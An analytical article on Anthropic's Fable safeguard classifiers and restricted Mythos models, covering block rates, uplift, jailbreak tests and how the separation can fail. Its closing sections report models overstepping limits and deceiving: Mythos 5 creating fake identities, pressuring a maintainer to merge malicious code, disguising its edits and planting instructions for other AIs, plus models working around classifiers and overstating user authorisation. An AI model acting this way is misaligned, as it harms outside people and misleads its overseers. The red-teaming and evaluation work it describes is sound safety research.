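Anthropic quantified the reduction in fallbacks but gave only a general assurance about the harmful requests. The list of newly permitted uses suggests that the improvement was real, because a question about a blood test has little to do with weapons research, and a model can answer many such questions without helping an attacker.

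The cybersecurity classifiers follow the same constitutional approach, and Anthropic presumably revises them similarly. However, harmless requests may be harder to separate out in cybersecurity than in biology, because a penetration tester and an attacker can send the same words, while a patient asking about symptoms rarely sounds like a virologist.

### From version 5 to version 5.2

Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback at launch, but most of those fallbacks were probably mistakes. If 4% of sessions triggered one and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at least 97% of the affected sessions would have been harmless. A session can contain many requests, so the classifiers may have blocked a much smaller share of individual requests.

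With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic permitted vulnerability searches in source code and trained the classifiers to trigger less often on defensive cybersecurity work. To test the classifier change, it sampled security-related traffic from two older Opus models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable at cybersecurity.

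Better recognition of harmless work and a more permissive policy therefore both contributed to the roughly 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions that some users could expect from version 5.1. Axios also reported 85% fewer biology interventions with that release. This is probably the same improvement made in August, not a further one, since Anthropic says it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

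Cybersecurity blocks fell by a further 60% with version 5.2. Help Net Security reported that biology blocks also fell by about 40% and all blocks by about 55%, across Anthropic's claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork.

These counts can't support Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. The tests of Fable 5.1 are more informative. Its classifiers scored at the top of the scale on a set of harmful examples covering the prohibited and high-risk categories, while blocking fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5's. This suggests that the classifiers improved rather than just becoming more lenient. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a classifier that flags every known kind of attack may still miss a new one.

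Anthropic also tested the safeguards in an internal evaluation where the attacker adapts. The attacker is a language model without safeguards that can call the protected model up to 400 times. It gets feedback on which attempts failed and can return to an earlier point to try something else. The goals include encrypting a victim's files and copying data out of a network, and a program checks whether each attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

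Outside contractors had little success against version 5.1 either. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for published vulnerabilities. It got no complete exploit from Fable alone, but got four with help from a weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used one of its automated attackers to put 200 harmful or dual-use questions to Fable and got useful information on two. Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. That seems fair for attackers with days to spend, but a well-funded criminal group could spend far longer than 74 hours.

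These results apply only partly to version 5.2, because Anthropic changed the safeguards enough to remove more than half of the cybersecurity blocks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, thezvi writes that Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards are similar to those of Opus 5.5. In September, Fable's safeguards had been stricter than those of the current Opus model, so some of the drop in blocks may come from a narrower safety margin. A narrower margin would not necessarily let more harmful requests through if the classifiers have become more precise. The best way to show that Fable 5.2 is as robust as 5.1 would be to compare them under the same adaptive attacks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and 5.1.

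## How much capability the safeguards hold back

Fable's refusal to answer hinders an attacker only if he can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Capability gain, or uplift, is how much more an attacker can do with a model's output than with the tools and models already available to him. At the June launch, Anthropic described uplift as help towards serious harm that a malicious actor could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. If a free hacking tool already includes an exploit for an old router flaw, the uplift from Mythos writing another is close to zero.

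As a formula:

gain = *M* − *B*

Here *M* is what an attacker can do with Mythos and *B* is what he can do with the best alternative. The gain from Mythos depends heavily on the choice of *B*. If the alternative is Fable with its classifiers blocking every dangerous request, the gain is nearly everything Mythos can do. The gain is smaller if the alternative is the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which has considerable hacking skill. A criminal will use whatever works best, so the baseline that matters most to a potential victim is the best model anyone can use, including models with published weights. Against that baseline, the gain shrinks whenever somebody releases a better model that anyone can use.

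### Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Anthropic's launch chart for Fable 5 used four tests, which the security company Endor Labs lists as Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench. These tests mostly measure how well a model attacks software and reproduces known flaws, and they are a poor guide to how well it repairs code. Fable 5's result on Endor Labs' own repair test was middling.

In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes in version 147 of the browser, which Mozilla has since fixed, and has to turn one into an exploit that reads and copies a secret. It gets five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all. A full exploit scores 1, and control of the processor's registers, a step on the way, scores 0.5. The setup leaves out the browser's sandbox, which would normally confine the exploit, so a full score doesn't mean the model could take over a Firefox user's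 computer.

For OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic gives the model about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where the flaws are. The model scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 0.4 for gaining the ability to write to memory, with a maximum of 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. For each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model gets a description of a known vulnerability and one attempt to reproduce it.

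The figures below for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 come from the system card Anthropic published in June. The last column comes from the launch chart.

| Test | What counts as success | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, fallback off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | No progress |
| OSS-Fuzz | Ability to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | No progress |
| OSS-Fuzz | Any memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | No progress |
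| CyberGym | Reproducing the described flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% | No progress |

The system card has no section on CyScenarioBench, the test of multistage operations, so evidence about that skill has to come from elsewhere.

Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grows as the task gets closer to a real attack. On CyberGym, the lead is only 5.7 percentage points. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 crashed about 1.3 times as many targets as Opus 4.8, gained the ability to write to memory on about 1.8 times as many, and took full control of 13, while Opus 4.8 took full control of none. On Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8.

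Part of this pattern may come from the tests themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that scores on many of the early tests comparing Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too close to the maximum to show much difference. Newer tests of exploitation showed Preview well ahead. CyberGym may likewise understate Mythos 5's lead because scores on it are near the maximum. The Firefox percentages probably exaggerate the lead, because they count only complete exploits, and Opus 4.8 often gained control of the registers but failed to finish. A skilled attacker might be able to finish such an exploit himself, in which case he would gain less from Mythos than a novice would.

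### What a blocked request leaves an attacker with

The finding that Fable made no progress describes Fable alone, because Anthropic turned off the fallback to Opus 4.8 for the chart.

A fifth test, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and its score is the share of 16 stages it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Mythos 5 scored 78%, Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.5 34%. When Anthropic ran the test with Fable 5's safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Fable may therefore typically have done some useful work before it was blocked, but Anthropic doesn't report how far it got, or what happened in the other three attempts.

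Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance on these tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's when the fallback is on, and concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift over that model. It infers this from how consistently the classifiers fired, and did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. If the inference is right, an attacker who makes direct requests to Fable 5 is no better off than one who uses Opus 4.8.

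Opus 4.8 still gives an attacker some help. It produced 22 full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 11 attempts on average to get one exploit, compared with just over one using Mythos 5. Someone who needs a single exploit and can wait might consider that a modest delay. But the 22 successes may have come from a few easy crashes, in which case even many more attempts would not help much with the hard ones.

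Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, which Anthropic presumably turned off for these measurements. Those safeguards are much weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short offensive tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic designed the tasks to be ones that earlier Opus models could usually do, so most of this difference probably comes from the safeguards. For a patient attacker with simple needs, *B* may not be far below Opus 4.8's full ability.

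Opus 4.8 is also no longer the best Opus model on sale, so an attacker blocked by Fable can try Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 instead. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench and Firefox.

### Finding and exploiting flaws with version 5.2

The clearest comparison for the current pair is the CVE Rediscovery test, which covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them (about 1,639) and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% (about 1,487), a gap of 8.3 percentage points.

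Finding 10% more vulnerabilities is therefore the same result as missing 44% fewer. The count of misses matters more to a defender, who wants to find every flaw in their software. An attacker may need only one flaw that works, and Opus 5.5 already finds most of the flaws. Attackers would gain the most from Mythos 5.2 when targeting software that others have already searched with weaker models.

The models may have seen descriptions or patches of these old vulnerabilities in training, which would raise both scores, perhaps unequally. The test measures how well the models find vulnerabilities, not how well they exploit them. It also doesn't measure what the safeguards hold back, because the public version can probably search source code for vulnerabilities too.

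Results on undiscovered flaws are harder to compare, but they suggest larger differences. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year, so it isn't fully independent. XBOW, an offensive security company, tested the older Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, XBOW found that Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code.

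Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, according to thezvi's report on the new system card. Some of the tasks have no solution, so its success rate on the solvable ones must be higher. Its ExploitBench score is now so close to the maximum that the test can hardly measure further progress. Fable's classifiers still block these skills, so the safeguards hold back far more capability in exploitation than in finding flaws in source code.

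### Attacks on simulated networks

Most of the figures above come from Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has independently tested the Mythos models on its own cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and tries to complete a 32-step attack to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

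An early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos 5 and a later version of Preview each succeeded in six of ten attempts.

The models did less well on two harder ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. The later Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 failed all ten of its attempts, even though it scored higher on Anthropic's own tests, but with so few attempts the difference may be due to chance. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. By June no model had completed it, and the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

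AISI concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. AISI's test ranges have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended bank. They may also underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model, because AISI caps the computation a model can use and has found that raising such caps changes the capability it measures.

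These ranges are relevant to which tier Anthropic assigns each model. In its framework, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but still added Fable's safeguards.

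According to thezvi, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2 either, although the model made substantial progress on CyScenarioBench. He asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, which is a fair question because the definition of Tier 2 in the June system card includes no test or score. Outsiders can see that the models are improving at multistage attacks, but they can't tell how close Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is to Tier 2.

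### The best models anyone can download

Other companies also sell strong models to the public, but with their own safeguards, so an attacker who switches models may face a different set of refusals. Models with published weights are a better baseline for the capability that nobody can withhold. Safeguards largely did not impede AISI's evaluations of two recent ones. One, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

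AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI matched each open-weight model with closed models that had similar scores, then compared the release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

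The lag was shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. It may be even shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag when it compared overall capabilities, not just hacking. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

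Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran its own code in V8, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so K3 was about five months behind on this range. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

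K3's 32% is also below the 40% that Anthropic measured for Opus 4.8. Different testers produced the two figures, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that in July, an attacker who could get past the safeguards on Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could use it to write exploits better than with any model available for download. Other attackers were better off with K3, which didn't refuse to help.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at security investigation and vulnerability discovery, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Compared with what open-weight models can already do, Fable's safeguards would hold back little by blocking searches for vulnerabilities, but a good deal by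 blocking exploits and long attacks.

The gap in exploitation may have narrowed since. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. This was Z.ai's own assessment. AISI has not published a newer estimate of the lag.

### How long withholding can matter

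In August, Anthropic wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. It has never claimed that it can keep these capabilities from attackers permanently. The open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months gives a rough length for the window. Counted from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April, the window would end between early August and early November 2026. For Mythos 5.2, the same calculation gives March to June 2027.

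The first of these windows may therefore have closed already, but AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. K3 still could not complete any ExploitBench exploit more than three months after that jump. GLM-5.3 may be closer to Preview, but the public evidence doesn't show whether any open-weight model now matches it.

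Withholding can remain useful after a window closes if the restricted models keep improving. Suppose the length of cyber task that the best models can complete doubles every *D* months, and open-weight models follow the same path *L* months behind. At any given time, the restricted models can then complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

In February, AISI estimated the doubling time *D* at 4.7 months. A lag of 4 to 7 months therefore gives a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. This is only a rough guide, since AISI measured the lag and the doubling time in different ways, and the April models exceeded the trend. But a vetted user of Mythos would have a lasting advantage over someone with a downloaded model, even though each skill stayed exclusive for only a few months.

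Repeated attempts may make up for some of the lag. AISI calculated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help if the model succeeds occasionally, as K3 did on The Last Ones, but not if the attack requires a step that the model can never do.

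Selling a public version may also shorten the lag. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both public models. The claim remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the claim is right, selling those models helped Z.ai catch up.

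## How the separation can fail

Most measurements of what Fable withholds come from tests in which the safeguards worked. When the safeguards fail, an attacker may get one useful answer or the whole model, depending on what failed.

### Failures of the classifier

The failure that helps an attacker least is an ordinary miss, in which the classifier doesn't recognise an undisguised dangerous request and Fable answers it. In the ExploitBench test of Fable 5, the safeguards flagged all but three of 410 attempts, so at most 0.7% were complete misses. ALICE, a company that tested very similar safeguards before the launch, found that they blocked borderline requests inconsistently, according to Anthropic's June system card. An attacker can't count on misses, because the same request may well be blocked the next time, but someone who needs only one exploit could still get lucky.

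A jailbreak is worse because it can work repeatedly, though many jailbreaks only produce answers within the safety margin. The classifier should have withheld these answers, but they would rarely help an attack. At the end of June, Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then as this kind, including the one from Amazon's researchers that preceded the model's suspension.

Outsiders will find that judgement hard to check. A researcher who gets a harmless answer and reports it immediately has shown that the jailbreak works on requests in the margin, but not that it fails on more harmful ones. To show that, someone would have to try the same approach on a request for ransomware, for example, and see it fail.

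A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific thing that the classifier exists to block. Before the launch, Trajectory Labs found one that let its testers use Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. They had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. They also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these didn't work on other tasks. Anthropic considers narrow jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do so little with each. That seems right for an attacker who wants to run a whole operation, but the Firefox jailbreak would be enough for one who lacks only that exploit.

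An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to look for a new bypass at every step. No universal jailbreak of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards is public, but AISI found one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI then updated.

In June, Anthropic expected Fable's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it never promised that they would hold indefinitely. It committed to updating them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. With its jailbreak framework, Anthropic also announced that security researchers could report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that companies use to collect reports of flaws. These measures should reduce how long a jailbreak keeps working once somebody publishes or reports it. But a criminal group would have good reason to keep its jailbreak secret, and Anthropic would then have to notice it in the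 traffic.

### Routes that leave the classifier untouched

An attacker can also gain access to the restricted version, where he needs no jailbreak for anything it permits. The simplest way is through a vetted account, which he might steal or obtain by lying in the application. What he can do then depends on the account's level of access. The model wouldn't write exploits for a Defense Access account, for example. He is probably harder to detect than a jailbreaker on Fable, because Anthropic expects a penetration-testing firm to request exploits.

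There is no public case of someone misusing a vetted customer's account. The closest is an April incident in which outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had been using the model regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group's members collect information about unreleased models in a private Discord chat channel. They apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic names its other models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

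Fortune (2026) adds that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to make its guess. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the supplier's systems.

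Anthropic's August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, seems to describe the same episode. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The flaw gave access for several weeks, and for about two of them that included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data. In Anthropic's account the outsiders got in with a key, and in the other they guessed an address, but both may be true.

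Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after people without permission had been able to use its most restricted model for roughly two weeks. The 30-day record of traffic began in June, so Anthropic may now be better able to notice such use itself. But it also has many more Mythos users to monitor than in April, when about 50 organisations had access.

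Stealing the weights would help an attacker most, because the safeguards that run outside the model would not apply to the stolen copy. Running it would require expensive hardware, which governments have but most criminals would have to rent. No theft of Mythos's weights has been publicly reported.

An attacker who distilled Fable would get only a weaker copy. Most of the requests can be ordinary programming questions, which the cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic has a separate classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so the attacker collects answers from a weaker model. At the June launch, Anthropic said it had identified large-scale attempts to extract the capabilities of earlier Claude models for competing models. No distillation of Fable has been publicly confirmed.

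### Tests of the safeguards

Nearly all public evidence about how well Fable resists attack concerns its classifiers. The table below lists the main outside tests of the launch safeguards, as Anthropic reported them in June.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two single tasks completed |
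| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful request answered |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, about five more looking for a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks |
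| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |

Anthropic built most of these tests around a common set of tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Earlier Opus models could usually do these tasks, so when a tester fails, the cause is probably the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model.

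The test that Anthropic cites most prominently is a bug bounty, in which it and the security company Gray Swan pay people for jailbreaks. Participants spent most of its 1,000 hours on the public part, where they attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because Anthropic has to train a probe for each model. The two tasks that participants completed were among the simpler ones and were more clearly dual use. Only the private part tested Fable 5 itself, and Anthropic's identity checks and the short duration limited the number of attempts.

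The bounty's rules also barred participants from using the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and from returning to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which completed 5% of its short tasks with Fable 5, could do both, and so could a criminal who writes his own software.

The unnamed partner and AISI got very different results when they tested the same launch safeguards. The partner sent single requests for help with planning an attack, writing an exploit or evading defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. AISI's testers developed their own technique and within a few hours were getting answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers can train a classifier against public techniques, so resisting those 30 is weak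 evidence that Fable 5 would resist a new one.

In about two more days, AISI extended its jailbreak to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. The model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row, but AISI could not reliably get it to complete an attack. AISI was still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned that the time it had taken doesn't measure how robust Fable is compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. This was still the most serious result of the launch tests, because AISI was moving towards a universal jailbreak after days of work rather than months.

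In an early test outside Anthropic's own programme, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used a testing framework he had written to give Fable 5 authorised, multi-step exploitation work. He told Information Age that Fable passed every turn to Opus 4.8 and that the safeguard held under sustained pressure, which he considers harder than resisting single requests. He called the result an early signal, not a scientific one. The test is a useful check on Anthropic's claim that the fallback works on long jobs, although the article doesn't say how hard he tried to disguise the work.

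By September, testers of Fable 5.1 were finding less. Trajectory Labs obtained four exploits from ten sessions, with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's policy allows every request made to Fable in those sessions, and none of them revealed the target or the purpose. When the testers did state the purpose, the safeguards blocked them. In three cases, the weaker model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable had written. In the fourth, for the old Log4Shell flaw, Fable wrote some of the parts and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

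Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable's contribution. If so, the testers gained little or nothing from Fable. Anthropic could easily test this by giving the same testers only the weaker model and counting the exploits, but it reports no such comparison.

Gray Swan also tried its automated attacker on 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, both of which the policy permits, but it produced no working exploit. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1 that it rates critical, the top level of its severity scale.

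Help Net Security reported that AISI, the research organisation METR and the company Frontier Design tested version 5.2's underlying model before release. These tests are mainly evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves, so they don't settle whether Fable 5.2's classifiers resist attack as well as those of 5.1.

### What a clean result proves

Testers who find no jailbreak have learned something about how often their attempts would succeed, and simple statistics can say how much. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past the safeguards, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then

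(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were large, a clean result would be unlikely. Setting this expression equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

After 300 attempts without a success, the testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. The private bounty had 2,000 submissions and no successes, which gives a limit of 0.15%. The public bounty had about 100,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak, which gives a limit of 0.003%.

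These limits are much too optimistic, because the attempts were not independent. If participants made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, they made one every 36 seconds on average, and many were probably small variations on an idea that had just failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the 100,000 attempts contained only 200 different ideas. Then *n* is closer to 200, and up to 1.5% of new ideas might work. At that rate, a few people with a hundred new ideas each would probably find one that works.

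The limit also applies only to attempts like those in the test. None of the 30 public techniques worked, yet AISI found a new one that did within hours. An attacker's *p* changes as he adapts. It may be almost zero for a week and then, once he discovers what works, close to one for every later attempt, until Anthropic finds out and retrains the classifier.

For this reason, the time skilled testers spent is more informative than the number of attempts they made. If five testers with API access worked for a month and found nothing, that would be better evidence for Fable than another 100,000 quick attempts. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, which is this better kind of evidence but less than two working weeks for one person.

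### Repeated attempts

A low rate of failure per attempt can still mean a high chance of failure overall. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of disguised exploit requests get past the safeguards, each independently of the others. An attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the guardrails, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If Anthropic closes his account after five attempts, the chance is 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5).

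| Chance that one attempt passes | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

Closing the account helps slightly more here than making the classifier ten times better, which would reduce the chance of success over 100 attempts to 9.5%. It also gives the attacker less feedback, since he learns something about what the classifier recognises from each block and sees only five blocks instead of a hundred.

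The table also shows that a moderate-sized test gives little assurance even when every attempt fails. After 300 failed attempts, testers can't exclude a success rate just under 1%, and at that rate someone who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once.

A limit on attempts per account stops helping if the attacker can open more accounts. With 20 accounts and five attempts on each, he again has 100 attempts and a 63% chance of success. The limit therefore works only to the extent that Anthropic can recognise the same person behind several accounts or make each account expensive to get. Anthropic also can't set the limit very low, because most blocks affect honest customers.

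### When several safeguards fail together

Anthropic doesn't expect any single safeguard to be perfect, and it combines several. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's own training lets 10% of disguised requests through, the classifiers let 1% through, and the later review of stored traffic misses half of what it should find. If these failures are independent, only 0.05% of the requests get past all three. But if every disguise that gets past the classifiers also gets past the model's training and the review, 1% get through, 20 times as many, and the other two safeguards add nothing to the classifiers.

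Fable's safeguards probably lie between these extremes. The trained refusals, the probe and the classifier all depend mainly on the conversation, so an exploit disguised as ordinary debugging may get past all of them. The probe also reads the internal numbers of the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. In a related case, Trajectory Labs' ten sessions with Fable 5.1, no individual safeguard malfunctioned. The rules allowed each request, and the harm arose only when another model combined the pieces outside Anthropic's view.

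Safeguards that use other information are more likely to catch what these miss. An identity check doesn't depend on how the attacker words a request, and a review of 30 days of traffic can connect requests from separate conversations. Although a clever prompt doesn't defeat them, such safeguards have other weaknesses.

A single event can also remove several safeguards at once. The people who used Mythos Preview in April had not been vetted, and the model had no blocking biology classifiers. The only remaining safeguards were the model's own training and whatever monitoring Anthropic had at the time, and the monitoring didn't find these users.

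### Harm that nobody requested

The model can also cause harm when nobody intends it, while carrying out a legitimate task. This has happened several times in 2026 during security tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the best-documented case, from July 2026. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one by having seven models try to solve them. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full skill. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

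In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The model also sent real people files and messages, some containing harmful code, and planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them.

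AISI noticed these actions on 28 July, three days after the first one, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. Its investigation has found no real-world harm, but AISI considers that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Across the 122 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often such runs with Mythos 5 go wrong. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belong to one sustained line of activity.

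The test itself also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because the model behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the model to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. AISI can't yet say how far the model understood that its actions were real.

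Anthropic has reported similar incidents from its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were again running without cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, but here they had internet access by accident, because of a mistake in another company's test environment. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

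Fable's classifiers were not switched on during these incidents, so the incidents are not evidence that the classifiers fail. Fable would probably have blocked AISI's challenge at the start, because solving it required attacking a practice network. But a classifier strict enough to stop the model would also have stopped the test, so misuse classifiers are a poor way to prevent this kind of harm for people who use Mythos. Professional testers also need the model to attack networks, which is why Anthropic lifts these safeguards for them.

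A classifier would also have trouble recognising the harm. A command that is legitimate against a practice machine can be a crime against a stranger's, and the text may not show the difference. Opening an account on a website or urging a maintainer to approve some code doesn't look much like hacking. Screening for malicious users wouldn't help either, because the testers at AISI had asked for nothing wrong.

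The same problem can arise in ordinary work. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and in every case the model was working to complete the user's task.

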